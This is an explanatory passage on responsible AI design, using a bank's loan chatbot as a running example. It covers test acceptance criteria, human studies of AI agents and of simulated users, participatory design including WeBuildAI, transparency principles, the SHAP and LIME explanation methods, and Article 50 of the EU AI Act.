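An acceptance criterion is the measurable result a test must show before a requirement counts as met. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, advise teams to make ethical requirements measurable where this is sensible and to avoid ones that nobody can verify. "Customers understand that the chatbot is an AI" is still too vague. The bank could write instead:

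*After a realistic chat about a loan, at least 180 of 200 customers, and at least 27 of 30 further customers who use a screen reader, answer correctly that they were talking to a machine.*

This version specifies the people, the task, the measure and the threshold. The separate threshold for screen-reader users prevents a good average from hiding a failure in a small group. The bank should set the numbers before the test, since it will be tempted to lower them afterwards. Statistics can't determine whether 90 percent is high enough, because that depends on what happens to the other 10 percent, so someone has to take responsibility for choosing the threshold.

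If 85 of 100 randomly chosen customers recognise the chatbot as a machine, the share among all customers probably lies between about 77 and 91 percent, given the margin of error. The bank therefore couldn't conclude that at least 80 percent of its customers recognise it as one.

A test without any failures can be especially misleading. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of the "rule of three": if an event does not occur in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. If 60 testers use the chatbot without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, all 60 testers would avoid a failure slightly less than once in 20 tries.

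For a bank with 100,000 customers, 5 percent is 5,000 people. To show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, the bank would need about 300 testers and no failures. The uncertainty is even greater for subgroups. If only 10 of the 60 testers were over 75, the rate among customers that age could still be as high as 26 percent.

These calculations assume that the team would have noticed a failure. When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients and for how long. This matters for AI because people don't always know when a system has harmed them. For example, an applicant can't tell from a single refusal that the system approves similar people of another ethnicity.

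### Testing chatbots and agents with people

A chatbot that performs well alone can still perform badly with users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what care each one called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or to a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine or trusted websites.

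Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 percent of conversations, but users often did not include it in their answer. This was partly because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users had to choose among them.

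Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages are probably out of date. But testing a model alone still doesn't measure the advice people end up with. A control group is also valuable because it shows how well people do without the system.

People also need time to learn what an agent can do. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested whether ten people became more comfortable delegating tasks to an agent over two consecutive days of use. A single session can't show this, although two days is still short compared with months at work.

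### Simulated users

Because studies like these are slow and expensive, many developers use a second language model to simulate the user. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and the team can repeat them after every change. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated users detected improvements between versions of a web page.

Two studies from 2026 checked such simulations against people. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles service requests, such as returning an order, from a customer played by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8 percent with the 31 simulators tested.

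The simulators made the job too easy. They tended to be polite, give all the details at once and react calmly to mistakes. Of the human customers' messages, 29 percent were short, compared with 1 percent of those from one model, GPT-4o. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructing a simulator to behave more like the people in the study improved some features but made it less like them overall.

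Zhou and colleagues also found that people considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic score marked as failures to be successful. The score may still be right, because a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record. A team needs both measures to check that the customer is satisfied and the record is correct.

The case against simulated users is stronger when a requirement concerns fairness, because a simulation can miss disparities between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and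 33.4 percent, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The simulation's average error was 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

In the same study, replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points. The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Some of the underestimate is probably an artefact, because the researchers defined the hardest tasks as those that failed in all five simulated runs, and a task can fail five times by bad luck.

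Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. This seems right, as long as the people include the groups most likely to fare badly. Simulators can find faults before they waste people's time, but a simulated customer who recognises the chatbot as a machine shouldn't count towards the bank's 180.

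### What a test can't settle, and what participants are owed

One weakness of studies with people is that most use proxy tasks. The people in both τ-bench studies played customers and lost nothing if the agent returned the wrong order. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, so their participants did not feel the stress of real symptoms. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully, or they might panic and leave more out, so it is hard to tell which way the results are biased.

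Many studies also recruit people who are easy to reach rather than a representative sample. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* had 23 men and 8 women, mostly frequent users of generative AI, and all ten people in *DoubleAgents* used it daily. If such people struggle with an agent, others probably will too, but their success is weak evidence that a customer who has never used a chatbot would succeed. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population but recruited everyone through an online platform.

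A result applies only to the version that people tested, and a supplier may update or withdraw the model behind a product within months. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was no longer available after October 2025. The bank should therefore record the model, instructions and interface it tested, and repeat at least part of the test when any of them changes.

Finally, the people in a study are also stakeholders. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) estimated that about 9 percent of papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, collected new data from people. Of these, 25.8 percent reported independent ethical review, 17.5 percent reported consent and 24.6 percent reported payment. McKee used a language model to classify the papers, and some researchers may have followed these practices without mentioning them. Even so, the figures are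 low for researchers who want to build trustworthy systems.

McKee proposes four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm), justice and accountability. Accountability is especially important when a company runs the study, because the company has far more money and legal knowledge than the participants. For instance, a confidentiality agreement may frighten participants out of reporting a danger. McKee also distinguishes taking part in a study from participatory design, in which people share power over what gets built.

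Bean and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent, and they paid participants even when a technical fault ruined the session. The bank's test of its notice raises a harder problem, because researchers can't find out whether the notice works if they tell customers beforehand that they will be talking to an AI. They could ask for consent to a study of "the bank's chat service", have an ethics committee approve the omission, and explain it afterwards, while participants can still withdraw their data.

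It would be harder to justify showing a weaker notice to half of the bank's real customers to see how many are fooled. They have not agreed to an experiment, and they may disclose things about their finances that they would not knowingly tell a machine. Volunteers with invented loans can test the weaker notice instead, although they have less reason to care whether a person or a machine is reading.

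## Involving affected people in design decisions

McKee's distinction between taking part in a study and sharing power over what gets built goes back to participatory design, which Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed in the 1970s. In *Scandinavian Design*, a first-hand account of two of their projects, Ehn starts from the ideal that everyone has a right to take part equally in decisions about their own life, and extends it to work. He also expects skilled workers to improve the systems they help design, but treats democratic participation as a goal in itself.

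### The union projects

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began the first project in 1971. Researchers initially planned to investigate computer systems with local unions as reference groups, but union members found that they couldn't apply the findings in their factories. Local unions then chose the problems, and the researchers assisted them. The best-known results were "data agreements" with employers. The national agreement of 1975 required managers to inform shop stewards about planned computer systems, in language that nonspecialists could understand, before putting their decisions into effect.

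Giving workers information and representation may not be enough to involve them in design decisions, as happened at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden. Management wanted to introduce a planning system that would split each repair into small timed steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Its project groups included union representatives but never discussed the basic question of how to plan the work. In 1976 the union started its own investigation, with 14 participants and help from researchers on the DEMOS project. The participants concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides agreed on its design and use, and management accepted this. Repair workers then did the design work in new planning groups, which proposed that everyone learn the whole repair cycle and that teams plan their own work.

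Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with workers before making major changes, but employers could still decide alone if the talks failed.

In the UTOPIA project (1981–84), newspaper graphic workers and researchers designed new tools together. The workers got little from diagrams of information flows but could contribute once they had mock-ups, including paper boxes that stood for a mouse and a laser printer. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, report that the supplier ran short of capital after trials at newspapers and that the system never came into use. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, a company that developed image-processing systems eventually bought it. Either way, there is little evidence that it changed newspaper work.

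Bjerknes and Bratteteig also criticise UTOPIA for serving one craft at the expense of others. They found that the resulting work agreements barely reflected the interests of the typists, who were women. More generally, they think that user participation had a limited effect on workplace democracy and that the research had drifted away from politics. In *Participatory Design that Matters*, Bødker and Kyng (2018) still called for its revival so that people could influence "big issues".

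### How much participants can decide

A user study and a participatory project may use the same interviews and mock-ups, but participants in a participatory project can change the decision. When the bank tests its chatbot's notice in a user study, the team learns from customers' answers whether the notice works, then decides what to do. In participatory design, the customers might decide that a person, rather than the chatbot, should deliver loan refusals.

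This power comes in degrees. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four modes of participation:

- **Consult.** People state their preferences and the developers decide. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave.
- **Include.** People discuss or add to something the project has already defined. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants mapped the governance of an algorithmic system called Avola, adding missing organisations and links. The researchers then merged the six maps.
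- **Collaborate.** People help create the design. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee defined its own categories of impact, which became parameters in an algorithm for allocating a budget.
- **Own.** People control both the process and its outcome. Delgado and colleagues mention African language-technology researchers who formed a collective to design and evaluate systems for their own communities.

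Only the last example comes from Delgado and colleagues. A project may not fit neatly into one mode, because participants can have a lot of influence over the interface and none over the model behind it. Delgado and colleagues therefore also ask why people are participating, which decisions are open to them, who is involved and what form participation takes.

They applied these questions to 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI. In most of the projects, participants had little power.

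| What happened | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community stakeholders took part throughout | 3 |
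| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for descriptions of AI design, so a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have qualified. The other figures are harder to attribute to selection, although the search covered mainly computing conferences.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who generally wanted to give participants more power but lacked time, money or management support. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one said, adding that this was better than nothing. Some teams used stand-ins for the people affected, such as teachers in place of children. The researchers did not interview any participants, so the study doesn't show whether participants found such brief involvement worthwhile.

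### WeBuildAI: letting models vote for people

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants unusually direct influence over an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations that distribute it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, and how much extra driving is worthwhile can't be settled by calculation.

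The study had 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions over the course of a year. The procedure had six steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders: travel time, the recipient's size, local food access, income and poverty, the time since its last donation, its recent total, and the type of food.
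2. Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. A program used these choices to estimate a weight *β* for each factor *x*. A recipient's score is *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …, and the person is more likely to choose the one with the higher score.
3. Participants who continued wrote their own rules, giving points to each factor. Most then answered more comparisons to retrain the first model.
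4. They compared the two models without knowing which was which. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
6. A dispatcher sees the top 12, with an explanation of how each stakeholder group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

The voting approach builds on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which applied it to dilemmas for self-driving cars.

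Among the 14 people with results for both methods, the learned models predicted an average of 83 percent of each person's answers to 50 new comparisons, and the written rules predicted 78 percent. But the method also influenced what people seemed to want. One staff member's written rules favoured poorer areas. The comparisons made her think about daily operations, and her answers gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more realistic. If she had only written rules, she would have entered the vote with different preferences.

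The voting rule is the Borda count. With *m* options, a voter's *k*th choice gets *m* − *k* points, so with three options the first choice gets two points, the second one and the last none. Nearly all participants wanted the groups to have unequal influence. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Here is an invented example with three food pantries, in which everyone within a group agrees:

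| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | B, C, A | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **111** | **130** | **59** |

Pantry B wins because no group ranks it last, even though A has the most first-choice votes. The Borda count tends to favour options that most voters find acceptable.

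The actual system divides each group's votes among its members, which gives each staff member about 15 votes and each recipient representative three. Participants justified this by pointing out that staff know the whole operation. Still, the organisation that runs the system has almost half the votes, and its dispatcher makes the final decision.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices. The Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent. The median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

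These results are good, but they don't show that participation caused them. Choosing recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, and Lee and colleagues did not test an algorithm designed by experts alone. The simulation also checked only whether a recipient handled that type of food and was open, while dispatchers may have had other reasons for their choices. The researchers had not yet deployed the system.

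Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned through the process that many gave considerable weight to recipients' needs. Participants generally came to trust the algorithm and the organisation more. One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. Participation can thus help people judge whether an organisation deserves their trust, even if they end up trusting it less.

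### Public input into language models

Developers of language models have tried to involve much larger groups. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to give feedback on its own answers. In its 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal or superior. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded similar experiments, which faced frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

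OpenAI later ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they did not. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in more public feedback of this kind.

This is consultation in Delgado and colleagues' sense, because the company wrote the document and decided which changes to make. Participants in Anthropic's project had more influence over the content because they could propose their own principles. *Living constitutions* (2026), from November, proposes that the public keep developing a constitution over time instead of contributing once. It describes the process as a starting point for discussion, not a finished method.

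### Objections and replies

Participation can lend legitimacy to a decision already made. McKee quotes Sherry Arnstein's 1969 verdict that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Delgado and colleagues warn that token participation may be worse than none, because it can displace something more meaningful. People also tire of participating, and *The Right to AI* (2025) cautions against repeated consultations without tangible results.

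The Örebro union set a good example in 1978 when it demanded to negotiate a project's directives before the project started, approve the design methods and conduct a parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment. An AI team could similarly agree with participants at the outset on what the participants may change, including whether the system gets built, and afterwards publish what changed. None of the 80 projects involved stakeholders in early discussions of what the stakeholders' role would be.

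A second worry is that companies get valuable work from participants for little or nothing. Paying people is the obvious remedy, but it doesn't necessarily give them power. A company can pay crowdworkers for every hour they spend labelling training data, which some researchers call "participation as work", without giving them any say in the system. WeBuildAI's participants had a say and received $10 an hour, so someone who finished all the sessions probably earned around $50 for helping to design an organisation's core policy. Workers can also use participation for their own ends. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use to evaluate employers and support one another. The paper also says that abstaining can be a form of participation, so a team shouldn't interpret silence as consent.

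The people who take part are often unrepresentative. All but one of WeBuildAI's participants were white, and none were clients, the people who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues left them out because clients generally knew little about how the food reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Pantry staff spoke on their behalf. People without a reliable phone or email address are easy to leave out of almost any project, yet they may need the food most. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and minority groups directly in the next version.

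Participatory design, however, often deliberately favours the people most affected, since a cross-section of the public is not always the right group to consult. For the bank's lending system, this would mean including applicants the bank has refused. People's views may also change, and one of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees compared modelling people's values to "trying to hit a moving target". A model that votes for someone therefore needs regular updates.

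Even members of a representative group may disagree, and the way a system combines their preferences can leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 60 percent of voters always prefer larger pantries, 40 percent always prefer smaller ones, and nobody cares about anything else. A system that averages a weight of +1 for each voter in the first group and −1 for each voter in the second gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. It always chooses the larger pantry, as it would if the minority had not voted.

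Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging angles instead. They treat each voter's weights as a direction and choose the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' directions. The two groups here are 180 degrees apart, so the task is to find the angle *a* from the majority that minimises

0.6*a*² + 0.4(180 − *a*)².

The resulting ranking is 72 degrees from the majority's. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two rankings agree on a share of 1 − angle/180 of all pairs, so the majority gets its way in 60 percent of comparisons and the minority in 40 percent. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, their method gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run, though not necessarily within each batch of decisions.

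Proportional results are not always sensible. In this extreme example, a direction 72 degrees from the majority's gives most of the weight to some factor that neither group cares about. The simple average may also deny a group its share less often than the example suggests. Baharav and colleagues tested several methods on three sets of real preferences, including WeBuildAI's, and found that voters were similar enough for even the simple average to give each group its share. The angular method helped substantially only after they selected data with more disagreement. Disagreement is likely to be greater for a language model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that principles chosen by a majority also govern the model when people who rejected them use it.

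General-purpose models are the hardest case because almost everyone is a stakeholder. A food charity can list the groups it affects, but a survey of a thousand people can't give the whole world control over a model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems assembled from parts that many stakeholders contribute. A Borda count could combine their choices, as in WeBuildAI. So far this is only a technical foundation, because the researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally and stress that they did not implement collective governance. *The Right to AI* suggests combining local autonomy with standardised guidelines.

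Local participation seems the most practical option. A bank can't ask everyone how a language model should behave, but it can let loan applicants and loan officers decide whether its chatbot should handle refusals. They would still have no say in how the supplier trained the model.

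## Transparency by design

Loan applicants may need to know what a model does even if they have no say in how a supplier trained it. Most organisations accept this in principle. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* found that transparency was the most common principle in 80 organisational policies and statements on AI, appearing in 61 of them. But "be transparent" is as vague as "be fair". For example, a bank could publish its source code and applicants would still not know why it refused them.

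Transparency by design means planning from the start what a system will disclose, to whom and in what form, and how the team will check that people have understood. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, turned the idea into nine principles modelled on privacy by design. They think transparency depends on people receiving and understanding information as well as on its release, and that it achieves little unless those people have somewhere to take a complaint.

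### Nine principles

The principles cover three phases: designing the system, informing people about it, and managing transparency in the organisation. The last column shows what each could mean for the bank's lending system.

| Phase | Principle | For the lending system |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Be proactive | The team rejects a model whose refusals nobody at the bank could explain |
| | 2. Cover the whole process | It documents how people collected and labelled the data, as well as how the model works |
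| | 3. Suit the audience | Applicants and regulators get different information |
| Information | 4. Explain the data and their use | The bank lists the data and says where a person can intervene |
| | 5. Explain and justify the criteria | It defends its use of postcodes or stops using them |
| | 6. Disclose risks and countermeasures | It says that errors are more common for people with short credit histories |
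| Organisation | 7. Allow inspection | Auditors can submit invented applications and compare the results |
| | 8. Respond to questions | Refused applicants get the phone number of a qualified person |
| | 9. Report regularly | The bank publishes the number of decisions, their outcomes and their accuracy |

The fifth principle is the most demanding because the bank can accurately describe how it uses postcodes without showing that a postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse someone a loan.

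Felzmann and colleagues derived the principles from academic literature and from policy and industry reports, and did not test them on a system. They call the result a tool for reflection and acknowledge that it lacks detailed technical instructions. They wrote it mainly for engineers, who can make a model inspectable but usually don't have the authority to staff a phone line.

More disclosure is not always better. Publishing training data can expose the people in it, and publishing the exact scoring rules can help fraudsters get around them. Disclosure also doesn't reliably increase trust. Felzmann and colleagues cite experiments on government transparency in South Korea and the Netherlands that found mixed and partly negative effects, though a fall in trust may be justified.

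### What to tell whom, and when

A team has to decide who needs to know what, when and in what form to tell them, and how to check that they understand. People usually justify explanations on the grounds that users of an AI system should know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that those who make a decision owe reasons to the people it affects. On this view, a bank owes a refused applicant an explanation even if its own staff understand the system perfectly.

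The table compares a loan applicant, an auditor of the lending system, and a caseworker at an employment office whose software flags people at risk of long-term unemployment.

| | Loan applicant | Caseworker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | The main reasons for the refusal, the data behind them, how to contest it | What a flag means, how often it is wrong, what the software leaves out | Data sources, error rates by group, changes between versions |
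| When | Before applying, and with the decision | While deciding on a case | At regular intervals and after complaints |
| Form | A short letter in plain language | A note beside the case file, in the terms of the job | Full documents, records and access for tests |
| Check | Can applicants state the reason and find out how to appeal? | Do caseworkers reject flags that the team knows to be wrong? | Can the auditor reproduce a published figure and trace a decision? |

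Information meant for one reader may be useless to another. Social media companies publish aggregate figures on the posts they remove, but Felzmann and colleagues note that individual users often don't find out why their own post was removed or how to follow up.

In her literature review, Simkute found that experts, among whom she includes social workers, reject many explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. A caseworker can't tell from a chart of statistical weights whether the software took into account that a client finished a training course last week. Simkute proposes fitting explanations to the user's expertise, the risk and the time available. Her framework is conceptual, so we don't yet know whether it leads to better decisions.

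### Datasheets, cards and decision logs

Developers use several kinds of document to record what others may need to know:

- A **datasheet** describes a dataset: why someone created it, whom it covers, how they collected and labelled it, which uses it is unsuitable for and who maintains it. The name comes from the sheets that accompany electronic components.
- A **model card** describes a trained model: its version, intended uses, test data, known limitations and performance, ideally with separate results for different groups.
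- A **system card** describes a whole product, including any filters and safeguards around the model and the tests for dangerous behaviour. AI companies often publish one with a major new language model.
- A **log of ethical design decisions** gives the question, the options, the evidence, the choice, the person who made it and the date for reviewing it. It can also serve as evidence after a failure.

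An unfair refusal may come from the data, the model or the team's decisions. The datasheet could show that the data include few self-employed people, the model card that the model makes more errors about them, and the log that the team knew this and accepted it.

This documentation is more useful to auditors than to applicants. A model card might list error rates of 8 percent for one group and 14 percent for another, but an applicant cannot learn from it what happened to their own application.

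Even specialists can struggle with material from outside their field. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of an automated credit decision. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

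The group was small and hand-picked, and it judged explanations of single decisions rather than datasheets or cards. But if people who work on AI and law can't follow such an explanation, most applicants probably can't either. State and colleagues also point out that the organisation and the applicant may have different interests. A bank may prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, which is a good reason to let someone else test it on applicants.

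### How SHAP and LIME explain a decision

Two widely used techniques, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature, such as income, contributed to a model's output. Both work on almost any model because they rely only on how its output changes when its input changes.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors. Suppose a model predicts that the average applicant has a 10 percent risk of default and that one particular applicant has a 30 percent risk. With only this applicant's income available, the expected prediction would be 14 percent. With only their record of missed payments, it would be 18 percent. The contribution of each feature depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

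| Order | Added by income | Added by missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points | 16 points |
| Missed payments first | 12 points | 8 points |
| **Average** | **8 points** | **12 points** |

The two averages add up to 20 points, the difference between this applicant and the average one. For *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*!] × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)],

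where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are available. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so in practice SHAP usually estimates the result.

LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they hold only for similar applications.

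Readers can easily mistake these numbers for the effect of changing an input. In the example, income contributed 8 points, but replacing this applicant's income with a typical one would lower the predicted risk by about 12 points, from 30 to 18 percent. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive explanation, which shows a similar application that got a different result.

The numbers also depend on what the software substitutes for a missing feature. It can use zero, the average, or values from other applicants, and each choice can produce a different explanation of the same refusal.

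Feature rankings can also mislead auditors who want to know how a model behaves overall. According to *Summarize with Caution* (2022), common tools rank features by the average size of their contributions across all the training data, although the underlying methods were not designed for this. A feature that adds 50 points for one applicant in 100 and nothing for the rest has an average of 0.5. It would rank below a feature that adds one point for everyone, even though it may decide the outcome for the few people it affects.

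### Do explanations improve decisions?

Early results were discouraging. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which machine learning practitioners and lay users misused such tools and trusted them too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones, without making their decisions more accurate.

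*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several other studies in which explanations increased accuracy or appropriate reliance, and describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting people's incomes. When the AI was right, participants who saw its predictions explained through examples were more accurate than those without any AI. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the predictions alone may have produced the gain. When the AI was wrong, explanations based on features tended to make people rely on it too much.

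Many studies also measure the wrong thing. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 papers that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only two that measured reliance.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) takes a better approach by looking at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Researchers can then measure how often people switch when the AI is right and how often they keep their own answer when the AI is wrong. An explanation that persuades people to always accept the AI's answer would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

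*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for a bank. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets covering areas such as credit and fraud. They saw the model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of a SHAP-type explanation, then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence. Across 3,735 reviews, no version improved their performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard technical measures of an explanation's quality also poorly predicted how clear people found it.

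If Oliveira e Silva and colleagues spread the reviews evenly, each condition had about 415, so the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. Higher confidence also doesn't prove that reviewers accepted more wrong scores, though the researchers reasonably see a risk of automation bias. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help.

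A bank should not assume that a SHAP chart will help its loan officers catch errors. It can test this by comparing officers who see only the score with officers who also see the chart. Whatever the result of the test, applicants should get reasons for the decision, because they need them to contest a refusal.

### The visible reasoning of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people may treat this text as an explanation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people can use it. They took GPT-5's correct solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems, written in six formats, and planted a single error in some of them. Fifty people then looked for errors and said which format they preferred.

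| Format | Preferred it | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
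| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. Participants also most often named the series of smaller problems as best for critical evaluation, but it led to the most false alarms.

The differences in false alarms could easily be due to chance. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so a rate of 19.2 percent means 5 mistakes in 26 judgements, and 7.7 percent means 2. The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. Lim and colleagues recruited participants in classes at their own university, so other users may do worse.

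Even a reader who follows every step of a model's reasoning text may misunderstand how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this by asking participants which earlier step had influenced a later one, then comparing their answers with measurements of what happened when a step changed. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42 percent of the time.

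Visible reasoning can still help someone check a calculation. But if a bank uses a language model to assess applications, it shouldn't present the model's reasoning text to a rejected applicant as the cause of the refusal.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required the more basic transparency of telling people that AI is involved. It places two duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and two on deployers, who use them in their work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the duties and exceptions.

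| System or output | Who must act | Duty | Exceptions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| AI that generates or manipulates images, video, audio or text | Provider | Mark the output so that machines can detect its origin | Help with standard editing |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it | Certain uses in law enforcement |
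| Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text with human review and editorial responsibility |

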